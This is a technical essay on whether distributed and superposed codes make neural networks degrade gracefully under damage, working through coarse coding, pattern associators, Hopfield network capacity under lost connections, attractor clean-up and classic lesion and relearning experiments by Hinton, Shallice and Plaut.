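# Superposition and distributed coding as intrinsic sources of graceful degradation

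## The claim, its terms and how it can be tested

Graceful degradation is a gradual loss of performance, rather than a sudden collapse, as more of a system's parts fail. Engineers usually have to add backup parts or error-correcting codes to achieve it. Since the 1980s, many researchers have held that artificial neural networks degrade gracefully without such additions. These networks consist of simple units, each with a number called its activation, and weighted connections through which the units raise or lower one another's activations. They argue that if a network spreads each item of knowledge over many units, and the same units serve many items, no single unit matters much, so damage slightly degrades every item instead of erasing some completely.

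The classic statement of the claim comes from Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP), the two-volume work that gave the approach its name. They write that performance within a brain region declines gradually as neurons die, with no critical point at which it breaks down, and give Alzheimer's disease as their example. In a conventional computer program, by contrast, one broken instruction stops every process that uses it. They describe the brain as highly redundant, losing performance roughly in proportion to the damage, and call this "a natural performance characteristic of PDP models". Most of the later argument is about the word "natural", because the passage leaves open whether the robustness comes from how the network codes its items, from surplus units, or from training.

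The idea predates the models. In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, cut away parts of their cortex, and found that the loss of the habit depended more on how much tissue he had removed than on where. By 1950 he was insisting that "there are no special cells reserved for special memories". In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of the 1986 work, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton credit him with the idea of distributed representation, though they think he overstated the case by treating broad regions of cortex as interchangeable. In the late 1960s holography supplied a physical model. A hologram records an image across the whole plate, so a fragment still yields the whole picture, but less sharply. Christopher Longuet-Higgins and his group at Edinburgh, including David Willshaw, built memory models on this analogy, then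 developed associative networks that stored many memories in one set of connections without using holography.

### The codes

The standard definitions come from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations*, another chapter of the 1986 work. In a local code, each item has one or more units of its own. In a distributed code, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit is part of many items' patterns.

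Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that has to record where a dot lies in a plane. A designer can tile the plane with small zones that do not overlap and give each zone a unit that becomes active when the dot falls inside. This is a local code, and if a unit fails, the network can no longer register a dot in that zone. The designer can instead use large circular zones that overlap heavily, so that a dot activates many units at once and its position is the area that all the active zones share. Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding, and they show that its accuracy in a plane is proportional to the number of zones multiplied by their radius. By that formula, removing one zone in ten makes positions about ten percent less precise, but as long as the zones are dense, the network can still register a dot anywhere in the plane. However, when several dots lie within the width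 of one zone, they can no longer be distinguished from the pattern of active units.

Distributed coding is compatible with the fact that different regions of the brain do different jobs. Hinton and colleagues place their distributed patterns inside specialised modules, such as one for mental images and another for sentence structure. The claim about damage therefore concerns scattered losses within a module, not the destruction of a whole module, which would eliminate the kind of content it represents.

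Distributed coding concerns the activity of units, while superposed storage concerns the connections between them. In superposed storage, many memories share one set of weights, and each memory adds a small change to many of them. McClelland and colleagues illustrate this with a pattern associator, a network that links patterns on one set of units to patterns on another. Their network has four input units for the sight of an object and four output units for its smell.

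- The sight of a rose is the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1) and its smell is (−1, −1, +1, +1). Each weight is a quarter of the product of the two activations it connects, so every weight is +0.25 or −0.25.
- The sight of a steak is (−1, +1, −1, +1) and its smell is (−1, +1, +1, −1). The same rule gives a second table of weights.

Adding the two tables stores both associations in the same network. Each sight still produces its own smell exactly because the two sight patterns are orthogonal, meaning that their entry-by-entry products sum to zero. The steak's weights therefore contribute nothing when the input is a rose. If the patterns were not orthogonal, the steak's weights would alter the output for the rose. This unwanted contribution from other items is called interference.

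The word "distributed" covers more than one property. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished in 1991 between codes that are merely extended, with many units for each item, and codes that are superposed, with the same resources representing different items. He took superposition to be the defining feature of distributed coding. LibreTexts attributes resistance to damage to extension, which seems right, since the two properties can occur separately. A code that gives every item ten private units is extended but not superposed, and it survives the loss of a unit because the remaining units duplicate it. If a single unit instead represents one item when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, the code is superposed but not extended, and losing that unit destroys both items. Superposition allows each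 item to spread over many units without a private set for each, so the code needs fewer units overall.

Feature superposition is a narrower notion, from recent work on interpreting neural networks. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in a space whose axes are the neurons. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. In feature superposition, the layer represents more than *n* features, so some directions have to overlap. The smallest case is three features in two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings for the other two are −0.5 instead of 0. A network can set negative readings to 0, so the scheme works well as long as the features seldom occur together.

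A code can be distributed without any feature superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂. A local code gives each feature its own neuron. If the feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, one neuron carries (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and the other carries (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2. Both neurons now take part in both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere in the intact layer, and adding the two activations and dividing by √2 recovers *x*₁ exactly. If the second neuron is removed, the same readout gives (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, so the damage halves the contribution from *x*₁ and introduces interference from *x*₂.

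Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, make a related distinction in a note on their superposition work. They divide "distributed representation" into composition, in which several meaningful features together describe an item, and superposition, and they argue that a code using both must trade one off against the other. Showing that a distributed code survives damage therefore isn't enough to support a claim about feature superposition, because the code may rely on composition instead.

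### What counts as graceful

Even a local code can meet Rumelhart and McClelland's criterion, a loss of performance about as large as the damage. If a local code stores each of a hundred items on its own unit, losing ten units loses ten items. Performance averaged over all items falls by ten percent, and it keeps falling linearly as more units fail. Yet each of those ten items is lost completely, which graceful degradation ought to exclude.

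A rotated version of the same code shows how much the result depends on the measure. Suppose there are a hundred features, each +1 or −1 at random, and a hundred neurons, with every feature spread evenly over all the neurons along directions at right angles to each other. Removing a fraction *f* of the neurons at random and keeping the old readout gives a mean squared error of *f* per feature, the same as in the local code. This is because rotation preserves lengths, so losing the same number of neurons removes the same amount of signal on average.

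What changes is where the error falls. In the local code it falls entirely on a fraction *f* of the features, whose readings drop to zero. In the rotated code every reading keeps 1 − *f* of its proper value and picks up interference with a variance of *f*(1 − *f*). If the task only requires the sign of each feature, modest errors do no harm. Treating the interference as normally distributed, one gets these figures:

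| Neurons removed | Features lost outright, local code | Wrong signs, local code (guessing the lost features) | Wrong signs, rotated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 15% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| 90% | 90% | 45% | 37% |

The rotated code has no advantage in squared error. It gives far fewer wrong answers under light damage, but much of that advantage is gone once nine in ten neurons are missing. The example has no spare capacity, meaning neurons beyond the minimum that the task needs, so the rotation can only redistribute a fixed total of error. An experimenter who reported only squared error would conclude that distribution had done nothing, and one who reported only the share of correct signs would miss that every reading had become worse.

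The choice of which units to remove also matters. McClelland and colleagues state that their pattern associator degrades gracefully when it loses whole units or random sets of connections. If it stores both the rose and the steak and then loses two of its four input units, the result depends on which two. For four of the six possible pairs, the sight of the rose still produces the right smell at half strength, with every sign correct. For the other two pairs, half of the output units fall to zero. If the first two units are missing, the rose and the steak are both reduced to (−1, +1), and no readout could separate them. This network therefore usually survives random damage, but someone who knew the weights could make it fail by removing the same number of units.

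Removing units distinguishes local from distributed codes better than adding noise to the weights does, provided the experimenter records what happens to each item as well as the average. A little random noise on every connection shifts every item slightly under any code, even a local one, so a smooth decline under weight noise is weak evidence of how the network codes its items. Hinton and colleagues used both kinds of damage on a trained word-reading network and reported that removing one unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words and did not erase any single word.

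McClelland and colleagues (1986) also use the term "graceful degradation" for tolerance of poor input, which is different from tolerance of lost units. They describe a memory model of two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks, in which each gang member has his own unit. Given a description with an error in it, the model still retrieves the right man unless the error makes the description fit someone else better. This tolerance is a property of a local code, and it would not help if the man's own unit were missing. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, argues more broadly that models with local units can show many of the properties of fully distributed ones, and notes that such models may also contain distributed representations. Good performance on faulty cues is therefore weak evidence of how well a network will work when it loses units.

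### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Calling this robustness intrinsic may mean that it follows from the form of the representation alone, and would exist even if nobody had trained the network. It may also mean that the robustness is a by-product of training that optimised the network for its function and did not reward surviving damage. Both can be true of the same network. Training might produce a distributed code because that code is accurate or efficient, and the code might then make the network tolerant of damage.

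To test robustness intrinsic to the code, one builds a code by hand or draws one at random, damages it, and compares it with a local code that has the same number of units and the same accuracy when intact. The pattern associator with hand-set weights and the rotated code above are examples. Neither was trained, so training cannot explain any robustness they show. Matching size and accuracy is important because a distributed code with more units than the local one may survive only because it has units to spare. Even a clean result leaves open whether trained networks use such codes.

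Testing whether robustness is a by-product of learning a task requires networks trained without damage, noise or dropout, a method that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. All three discourage dependence on any one unit. The word-reading network of Hinton and colleagues had noise built in, because it consisted of stochastic units, which switch on and off partly at random. Its tolerance of damage therefore cannot count cleanly as a by-product of learning to read words. The test must also control for network size, because designers often give networks more units than the task requires.

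Testing the claim also requires looking inside the trained network. The psychologist Martha Farah argued in 1994 that damage to a PDP network could produce deficits as selective as those of some brain-injured patients, and that a selective deficit therefore need not reveal a local function. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone replied in 2005 that she had assumed, without checking, that such networks are distributed throughout. According to LibreTexts, they trained a network on a logic problem, worked out what each of its 16 hidden units (those between input and output) was doing, and then removed the units one at a time. The more local a unit's role, the more severe and specific the deficit. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce partly local codes, so an experimenter who measures only the decline in performance may wrongly attribute it to a distributed code. It cannot show how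 common partly local codes are, because it tested only one small network on one task.

Gene regulatory networks, sets of genes whose products raise or lower one another's activity, are a useful comparison because the same question arises about them. Biologists have debated whether selection favoured these networks' tolerance of mutations for its own sake or whether the tolerance is a consequence of how such networks work. They have set out explicit rival hypotheses, which they call adaptive, congruent and intrinsic.

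## Why losing a few units or connections need not lose an item

Averaging protects a distributed code, and randomly drawn codes are the simplest example. Each unit carries a little information about an item, mixed with much more interference from other items. A readout that adds up many units strengthens the information, while most of the interference cancels. Removing some units makes the average noisier, but it usually still gives the right answer.

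### Averaging over units

Suppose a layer has *n* units, and each item is a random pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to every unit. When *k* items are active together, each unit's activation is the sum of the values those items assign to it. To test whether an item is present, a readout multiplies each unit's activation by the item's value for that unit, adds the products and divides by *n*.

If the item is present, it contributes +1 to every product, since −1 times −1 is also 1. These contributions average 1, which is the signal. Each of the other *k* − 1 items contributes +1 or −1 to each product at random. The sum contains *n*(*k* − 1) of these random signs, so dividing it by *n* leaves interference with a mean of zero and a variance of (*k* − 1)/*n*.

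Now remove a fraction *q* of the units at random and leave the readout as it was. The signal falls to 1 − *q*. The variance of the interference falls as well, to (1 − *q*)(*k* − 1)/*n*, because fewer random terms remain. Dividing the signal by the standard deviation of the interference gives

√((1 − *q*)*n*/(*k* − 1)).

The code tolerates the loss of units because this ratio grows with the square root of their number, so losing half of them lowers it by only 29 percent. With 1,000 units and 11 active items, the ratio is 10 in the intact layer, 7.1 after half the units are lost and 3.2 after nine in ten are lost. A single unit alone would give a ratio of only 0.32. Because each unit contributes so little, the readout can work without any one of them.

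Turning these ratios into error rates requires a decision rule. The natural one is to count an item as present when its reading exceeds half the surviving signal, since an absent item reads zero on average. The table is based on the assumptions that interference is normally distributed and that 11 items are active in every case, so an absent item receives slightly more interference than a present one.

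| Units removed | Signal-to-interference ratio | Present items missed | Absent items wrongly reported | Present items missed if the threshold stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.00003% | 0.0001% | 0.00003% |
| 30% | 8.4 | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 7.1 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 50% |
| 70% | 5.5 | 0.3% | 0.5% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 5.7% | 6.6% | over 99.9% |

The last column describes a readout that keeps its original threshold after the damage. Once half the units are gone, the average reading for a present item is exactly 0.5, so the readout misses half the items even though the surviving units could still identify nearly all of them. As damage increases from 30 to 60 percent, the miss rate jumps from under 1 percent to 94 percent. The same code would degrade gracefully if the threshold were lowered as the signal weakened.

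Some readouts don't need adjusting. A readout that picks the item with the highest reading is unaffected when all the readings shrink together. The same is true of a readout that uses only the sign of a reading, as in the rose and steak example, because zero remains the midpoint however weak the signal becomes. So even an account of robustness intrinsic to the code has to specify how the rest of the system reads the code.

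### Private copies and shared units

A local code can also use 1,000 units. If there are 100 items, each can have ten units of its own, and an item is lost only when all ten fail. If a fraction *q* of the units fails at random, the probability of losing a given item is *q*¹⁰, which is 0.1 percent when half the units fail, 3 percent when 70 percent fail and 35 percent when 90 percent fail.

Localists object to the PDP claim on the grounds that spare units provide the protection and distribution is unnecessary. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, Page (2017) defines a local code as one in which each familiar item has at least one unit that responds most strongly to it, and he explicitly allows several. He argues that having several units for the same face would prevent what the psychologist Max Coltheart calls "graceless degradation", the complete loss of response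 to a face when one unit fails.

Plaut and McClelland replied to Jeffrey Bowers, another defender of local codes, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010). They acknowledge that most localist theories assume redundant copies of each unit. They also describe a model of word reading that has only one unit for each word and stops treating "time" as a word if it loses that word's unit. That model is fragile because it has no copies, so it is little evidence that local codes with copies are fragile.

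In this example, the local code with copies makes fewer errors than the distributed code, assuming that its units are free of noise and that one surviving copy is enough to register an item. When 11 of the 100 items are active and half the units are missing, the local code makes about 0.01 errors per presentation, compared with 0.04 for the distributed code. With 90 percent of the units missing, the local code makes 3.8 errors and the distributed code makes 6.5.

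However, the codes fail in different ways. At 90 percent damage, the local code has permanently lost about 35 items but still registers the other 65 perfectly. The distributed code has lost none, and it still registers each item about 94 percent of the time. If graceful degradation requires that no item be lost completely, the distributed code degrades more gracefully, though it makes more mistakes.

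Evidence from brain damage doesn't easily distinguish a distributed code from a local code with copies. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) argues that neurons dedicated to one familiar person or object have little or no effect on recognition, partly because it found no reported case of someone losing recognition of a single, highly familiar object. But a local code with copies would rarely produce such a case either. With ten copies per item and one neuron in ten dead at random, the chance that a given item is lost is one in ten billion. The same article cites a 2002 study of monkeys by Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels, who found that leaving neurons specific to one category out of their analysis had no effect on categorisation performance. This is good evidence that the other neurons carried enough information, but it doesn't show how the monkeys would have performed if the category-specific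 neurons had been removed.

The best reply to the localist objection is that a distributed code can hold more items in the same units. Each unit helps to protect every item, whereas a private copy protects only one. The interference in a reading depends on how many items are active at once, so the chance of missing a present item stays the same however many items the layer stores. Storing more items only creates more opportunities for false reports. The next table gives the average number of errors per presentation when half of the 1,000 units are missing and 11 items are active.

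| Items the layer knows | Copies of each item in the local code | Errors, local code | Errors, distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.37 |

With 10,000 items, the local code runs out of units, while the intact distributed code would still make only about one false report per hundred presentations. The localists are right that surviving damage requires spare units, but a distributed code lets all the items share them, which becomes more valuable as the number of items grows.

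The advantage depends on few items being active at once. If all 100 items in the first example were active together, the ratio would be only 3.2 even in the intact layer, and the readout would miss more than 5 percent of them. A local code with copies would register all 100 without error. Hinton and colleagues noted that if features are so dense that local units would be active about half the time, coarse coding can only make matters worse. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues consider the hypothesis that some cortical neurons are highly selective because this lets short-term memory keep several items active at once.

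A distributed code has no safety margin if it uses every possible pattern to represent an item. Ten units that are each on or off have 1,024 possible patterns. If each pattern stands for a different item, the code stores as many items as it can, but losing any one unit makes each item indistinguishable from one other. Making every pair of items differ in at least two units would prevent this, but the code would then store fewer items.

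Page reports that Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys in 1996 and estimated that *N* such neurons could distinguish about 3 × 2^(0.4*N*) faces with 50 percent accuracy. They took this exponential growth as evidence of a distributed code, because with one neuron per face, the number of distinguishable faces would grow only in proportion to the number of neurons.

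Page disputes the inference. A local unit for one person's face also responds, more weakly, to similar faces, so an experimenter who records from more local units learns more about which face is present. He simulated a local network on 110 faces, each described by 50 numbers, and reports that it reproduced the pattern in the monkey data. This seems a sound objection to using exponential growth as a test.

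His argument also implies that if the rest of the brain uses those weaker responses, the surviving neurons could identify a face whose own neurons had died. The local code would then tolerate damage much as a distributed code does. This would not work if the rest of the brain uses only the most active neuron's response, and the recordings don't show which it does.

### Many memories in the same connections

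Averaging protects memories in connection weights for the same reason it protects patterns of activity. Hinton and colleagues explain that the many small weight changes that store an item add up for that item (their "conspiracy effect") and mostly cancel out for unrelated items.

The Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, is simple enough to analyze exactly. Hertz, Krogh and Palmer (1991) set out the mathematics in *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation*. The network has *n* units, each +1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. To store *p* random patterns, one sets the weight between two units to the product of their values in each pattern, summed over all patterns and divided by *n*. In recall, the units start near one of the patterns and take turns adopting the sign of their weighted input until nothing changes, which can correct errors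 in the starting pattern.

When the network is exactly in one of its stored patterns, each unit receives its correct value, +1 or −1, plus interference from the other patterns, which Hertz and colleagues call crosstalk. The variance of the crosstalk is *p*/*n*. This ratio, called the load, corresponds to (*k* − 1)/*n* for active items. A unit flips to the wrong value when the crosstalk opposes the correct value and is larger than 1. This happens to 0.1 percent of units at a load of 0.105, 1 percent at 0.185 and 5 percent at 0.37.

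These percentages count only the first flips. Every wrong unit also sends wrong input to all the others, which may then flip as well. In 1985, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that the network can withstand this up to a load of about 0.138. Just below that limit, as Hertz and colleagues explain, about 0.4 percent of the units are unstable at first and about 1.6 percent flip before the network settles. Above it, flips keep causing more flips, and the network ends up in a state with little or no resemblance to the pattern it started from. All the patterns were stored in the same way and are subject to the same load, so in a large network they become unusable together.

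If a random fraction *q* of the units disappears, the remaining units form a smaller Hopfield network that stores the same *p* patterns at a load of (*p*/*n*)/(1 − *q*). A network that starts at a load of 0.05 reaches 0.138 after losing 64 percent of its units, while one that starts at 0.13 reaches it after losing only 6 percent, even though both use the same storage rule and spread each memory over all their connections.

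Removing a random fraction *q* of the connections, while keeping all the units, has roughly the same effect. The signal at each unit falls to 1 − *q* and the variance of the crosstalk falls to (1 − *q*)*p*/*n*, so the ratio of the signal to the crosstalk's standard deviation is again what it would be at a load of (*p*/*n*)/(1 − *q*). Each unit compares its input with zero, so the weaker signal does not require a new threshold.

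### How good the rough estimate is

This rough estimate is too pessimistic for connections because it treats all the noise as if feedback amplified it. In an intact network near its limit, feedback does amplify the crosstalk. Units in the wrong state pull the network slightly towards other stored patterns, which strengthens the interference from those patterns. Cutting connections at random adds noise that doesn't favour any stored pattern, so feedback doesn't amplify it in this way.

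Hertz and colleagues cite an analysis by Sompolinsky for the finding that when a cut removes both directions of a connection, the number of patterns the network can store remains proportional to *n*. A sharper estimate comes from adding the missing connections to the standard equations for the Hopfield network as a fixed source of noise. The highest load that the network can bear is then the largest value, over all positive *y*, of

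erf(*y*)² / (2*y*² [*r* + *q*/(1 − *q*)]).

Here erf is the error function, and the network settles with a fraction (1 − erf(*y*))/2 of its units wrong. Crosstalk is amplified by a factor of *r* = 1/(1 − *C*)², where *C* = 2*y* exp(−*y*²)/(√π erf(*y*)). The term *q*/(1 − *q*) is the noise from the cuts. With no damage, the largest value is 0.138, as expected.

Solving for *q* gives a tolerable loss of about 77 percent of connections for a network with a load of 0.05, and about 8 percent for one with a load of 0.13. The rough estimates of 64 and 6 percent therefore understated the tolerable damage, but the main conclusion still holds that the lightly loaded network tolerates about ten times as much.

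The formula can be checked against a second kind of damage, which keeps the sign of each weight but discards its size. By the same reasoning, this adds as much noise as cutting 36 percent of the connections, so the formula gives a limit of 0.102. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) reports that Sompolinsky found a capacity of about 0.10 for a network with two-valued weights of this kind. The exact strength of each connection evidently matters little in a lightly loaded network, though a network with a load of 0.13 would fail if it kept only the signs of its weights.

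The formula also shows that, at a load of 0.05, about 0.1 percent of units settle to the wrong value when half the connections are lost, about 1 percent when 70 percent are lost, and about 4 percent when 77 percent are lost. Slightly more damage destroys recall of every pattern. A large, densely connected Hopfield network thus has a critical point, whereas Rumelhart and McClelland had described performance that declines without one. An experimenter who stopped at 70 percent would have seen no sign of this point.

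Whether recall fails abruptly depends on the wiring as well as the storage. Hertz and colleagues describe a network that Derrida, Gardner and Zippelius analysed in 1987, in which each unit keeps an average of only *K* connections out of a vastly larger possible number, and the two directions between a pair of units are cut independently. Errors then seldom travel back to the units that caused them. Recall declines smoothly to zero as the network approaches its limit of 2/π, or about 0.64, stored patterns per remaining connection.

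Suppose such a network starts with 0.3 patterns per connection, at which their equation gives about 5 percent of units wrong. Cutting another 40 percent of the connections raises this to 19 percent, cutting 50 percent raises it to 34 percent, and cutting 53 percent raises it to 50 percent, which is no better than chance. The errors never jump suddenly, but over most of the decline this network makes more of them than the dense one did. Superposed storage can therefore fail gradually or suddenly.

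### Conditions behind the calculations

All these results depend on having many units. The rose and steak network had only four inputs, so it had little to average. In a real brain, far more neurons can respond to each item, even if they are only a small share of the total. Plaut and McClelland cite an estimate by Quian Quiroga and colleagues that a familiar item activates about two in every thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a memory region deep in the brain. That region has roughly a billion neurons, so each item would activate about two million.

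The units must also contribute about evenly, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Suppose one unit carries half of an item's signal and 999 others share the rest. Losing that one unit removes half the signal, so the amount that survives random damage varies about as much as it would in a code with only four equal units.

Averaging removes interference only if it is independent from unit to unit. If the interference at any two units in the first example had a correlation of just 0.01, the ratio in the intact layer would be 3.0 instead of 10. Losing half the units would lower it only to 2.9, because the extra units had been contributing so little. A flat damage curve can therefore be a sign that a code uses its units inefficiently.

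Similar items cause the same trouble in stored memories. Hertz and colleagues explain that a standard Hopfield network may fail to recall correlated patterns reliably even when it stores very few of them. They describe the pseudo-inverse rule, which sets the weights so that the overlaps between patterns cancel exactly. It can store up to *n* − 1 patterns as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. But exact cancellation requires all the connections, so random cuts bring back some of the interference.

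As the rose and steak network showed, damage also has to be random with respect to what the units are doing. In the example with 1,000 units and 11 active items, losing 175 random units would hardly matter. But someone who knew the patterns could pick the 175 or so units that contributed most to one item's reading and bring that reading to about zero. This attack is narrow, because it would need a different set of units when the item appeared with different items.

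Finally, the network must have spare capacity, which depends on the learning rule as well as the network's size. A load of 0.13 nearly fills a Hopfield network that uses the simple storage rule. According to *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories*, the best choice of weights could store up to two random patterns per connection, or 0.83 if each weight had only two possible values. A network that stored nearly that many patterns could spare almost no connections, however widely it spread each memory.

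## Settling into stored patterns, and the first damage experiments

Averaging limits how far damage can distort a pattern of activity, and feedback can remove the distortion. If the units that carry a pattern are connected to one another, and learning has made certain patterns stable, a distorted pattern can change step by step until it matches a stable one. Researchers call the stable patterns "attractors" and call the repair "clean-up". Several of the best-known damage experiments used networks with clean-up, so their results combine the effects of a distributed code with those of feedback.

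### How feedback repairs a pattern

Hinton and colleagues treat each connection as a small plausible inference from one feature of an item to another. A positive weight makes two features likely to occur together, and a negative weight makes them unlikely to. Any pattern of activity fits some of these inferences and violates others. A pattern is stable if it violates them less than any neighbouring pattern does.

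If units take the values +1 and −1 and each weight is the same in both directions, the total violation can be measured by the network's energy,

*E* = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ,

where *s*ᵢ is the state of unit *i* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between units *i* and *j*. Under the Hopfield network's recall procedure, no change can raise the energy. Since there are only so many patterns, the network eventually reaches one that no single change can improve.

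Suppose ten units store the meanings of "peach" and "apricot", which have the same values on six units and opposite values on the other four. The weights follow the Hopfield rule, and to keep the arithmetic simple, each unit also connects to itself. The network's overlap with a word is the number of units that match its meaning minus the number that don't, divided by ten. Each unit's input is then peach's value for that unit times the overlap with peach, plus apricot's value for that unit times the overlap with apricot.

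Damage elsewhere in the network might deliver the meaning of "peach" with errors in two of the six shared units. The pattern then matches peach on eight units and apricot on four, so the overlaps are 0.6 and −0.2. The two words have the same stored values on the shared units, so the overlaps add to give a push of 0.4 toward those values, which corrects both errors. On the other four units the stored values are opposite, so the second overlap is subtracted from the first. This gives a push of 0.8 toward peach, and the network settles on the correct meaning.

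If the errors fall on three of the four units that distinguish the words, the pattern matches peach on seven units and apricot on nine, giving overlaps of 0.4 and 0.8. Apricot therefore has a 0.4 advantage on the distinguishing units. The last correct one flips, and the network settles exactly on the pattern for apricot, which is the wrong meaning.

Clean-up therefore tends to make an answer either entirely right or entirely wrong. Average performance over many words and trials can still decline gradually, because each increase in damage pushes only some patterns closer to the wrong attractor.

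### The word-reading network of 1986

Hinton and colleagues tested these ideas on the link between a word's spelling and its meaning. They chose this link because it seemed to favour local codes. Similar patterns in a distributed code tend to have similar effects, but words with similar spellings don't have similar meanings.

They first worked out how shared units could manage such a mapping without any feedback. Each intermediate unit responds to a set of *w* words and supports every feature of meaning that belongs to any of them. Each word activates *u* of these units, and a feature becomes active only if all *u* support it. The word's own features always pass this test. If each feature belongs to a fraction *p* of all meanings, a wrong feature passes with probability

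*f* = [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*w*−1)]^*u*.

If *p* = 0.01, with 40 words per unit and ten units per word, the network serves four times as many words as it has intermediate units, yet each wrong feature appears with a probability of only 0.000013. That probability rises to 0.00004 if one of a word's ten units is missing, and to 0.0036 if half are missing. If there are 1,000 possible features and each meaning has about ten, the intact network would add one wrong feature in about every 80 words. A word that had lost half its units would gain three or four wrong features each time, which is enough to make clean-up useful.

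The calculation assumes that the threshold for activating a feature falls as units disappear. If a feature still needed ten votes, losing one unit would prevent every feature of the words that used that unit from activating. Hinton and colleagues mention an alternative in which each intermediate unit vetoes the features that none of its words has. A missing veto then does no harm as long as another unit vetoes the same feature, and no threshold has to change.

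The simulated network had 30 letter units, 20 intermediate units and 30 meaning units. The letter units formed three groups of ten, one for each position in a three-letter word. Each word's meaning was a random pattern in which every meaning unit had a 20 percent chance of being active. The meaning units connected to one another, which made clean-up possible, but the letter units could affect them only through the intermediate units.

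After long training on 20 words, the network produced exactly the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time. Hinton and colleagues then removed single intermediate units. With one unit missing, the network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests (1.4 percent), and the errors were typically spread over several words.

A local code with the same 20 intermediate units would have one for each word, so losing a unit would erase one word, or 5 percent of the vocabulary. If all words came up equally often, that would cause 500 errors in 10,000 tests, all on the same word. The distributed network made fewer than a third as many errors and spread them over more words. It had more spare capacity than the local code because 20 on-off units can form over a million patterns, and the network needed to distinguish only 20.

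Of the 140 errors, 83 exactly matched the meaning of another word. Random corruption could hardly have produced so many matches, since 30 on-off units have about a billion possible patterns and only 20 were word meanings. Feedback must have completed most of these wrong patterns. Some of the other errors had just one or two features missing or added.

Hinton and colleagues compare the exact substitutions to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, in which a person shown the word "peach" may say "apricot". Such errors seem puzzling if reading depends on finding a word's own unit, because the person must have found "peach" to say a word so close to it in meaning. In a network with clean-up, the error can occur when the letters bring the meaning units only near the right pattern and the units then settle into a neighbouring attractor.

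It is hard to attribute the network's tolerance of a missing unit to the code alone, because its units also switched on and off at random during learning. The network was a Boltzmann machine, in which a unit with net input *x* switches on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*/*T*)), where *T* is a "temperature" that sets the amount of randomness. Learning compares how often pairs of units are active together when the correct answer is imposed with how often they are active together when the network runs without it.

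A unit that should be on is off 12 percent of the time when *x*/*T* = 2. Weights that relied on that unit alone would often give the wrong answer even in the intact network, which pushes learning toward weights that rely on several units. This pressure weakens as inputs grow stronger, since at *x*/*T* = 5 the unit is off less than 1 percent of the time. Even so, training exposed the network to something like brief unit failures.

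### Relearning and the words left out

In a second experiment, Hinton and colleagues added random noise to every connection into or out of the intermediate units. Accuracy fell from 99.3 to 64.3 percent. The starting figure was lower than 99.9 percent because they gave the network less time to settle. When they retrained the network, it improved much faster than it had from the same accuracy during its original training.

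They explain the speed of relearning by the geometry of the weights. A network that is 64 percent correct partway through its first training still has much to learn, whereas a damaged network with the same score has near-perfect weights that have been randomly displaced. Some of those displacements cause large errors, and learning can correct them quickly because it adjusts weights more when they have a larger effect on the error.

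More surprisingly, when they left a few words out of the retraining, the network improved substantially on those words too, although their meanings were random and unrelated to the words it was practising. Every weight helps to store every word, so removing noise from the weights for some words also helps the rest. A code with a separate unit for each word wouldn't show this effect, so Hinton and colleagues call it a "qualitative signature" of distributed representations.

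The effect is a less reliable signature than that phrase suggests. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tested it with a network that Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice had built to model deep dyslexia. He cut enough connections to reduce correct reading to about 20 percent, retrained the network on half its 40 words, and measured how well it read the other half. He repeated this for 20 random lesions in each of two places.

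- When he cut half the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the practised words rose above 90 percent within 20 passes through the list. The unpractised words rose from 20 to 68 percent.
- When he cut 30 percent of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units, the practised words took more than 40 passes to reach 90 percent. The unpractised words did not improve, and if anything got slightly worse.

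Plaut's explanation is that retraining some words helps others that share their weights only if the same weight changes suit both. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so retraining some of them restores connections that the rest can use. The connections from the letters have to turn visually similar spellings into unrelated meanings, so a change that helps one word is as likely to hurt another as to help it. Cuts between the intermediate and meaning units gave a result between these two cases, with words that were not retrained improving about a quarter as much as those that were.

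A network that fails to recover unpractised words may therefore still have a distributed code. Some patients do recover unpractised words. Plaut describes a postal worker with brain damage who practised 12 of 24 irregular words such as "cough" and "bough". His score rose from 4 to 12 on the practised words and from 1 to 7 on the other 12. Other patients relearned only what they had practised, which Plaut suggests could reflect damage closer to the visual input.

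### Damage to larger networks, and to particular kinds of knowledge

The network that Plaut used first appeared in a 1991 study by Hinton and Shallice. It used 28 letter units and 40 intermediate units to map the letters of 40 short words onto 68 features of meaning. A separate group of clean-up units received activity from the meaning units and sent it back to them. Hinton and Shallice trained the network by back-propagation, which traces output errors backwards to adjust the weights. This method doesn't rely on units switching at random, so it removes one complication of the 1986 experiment.

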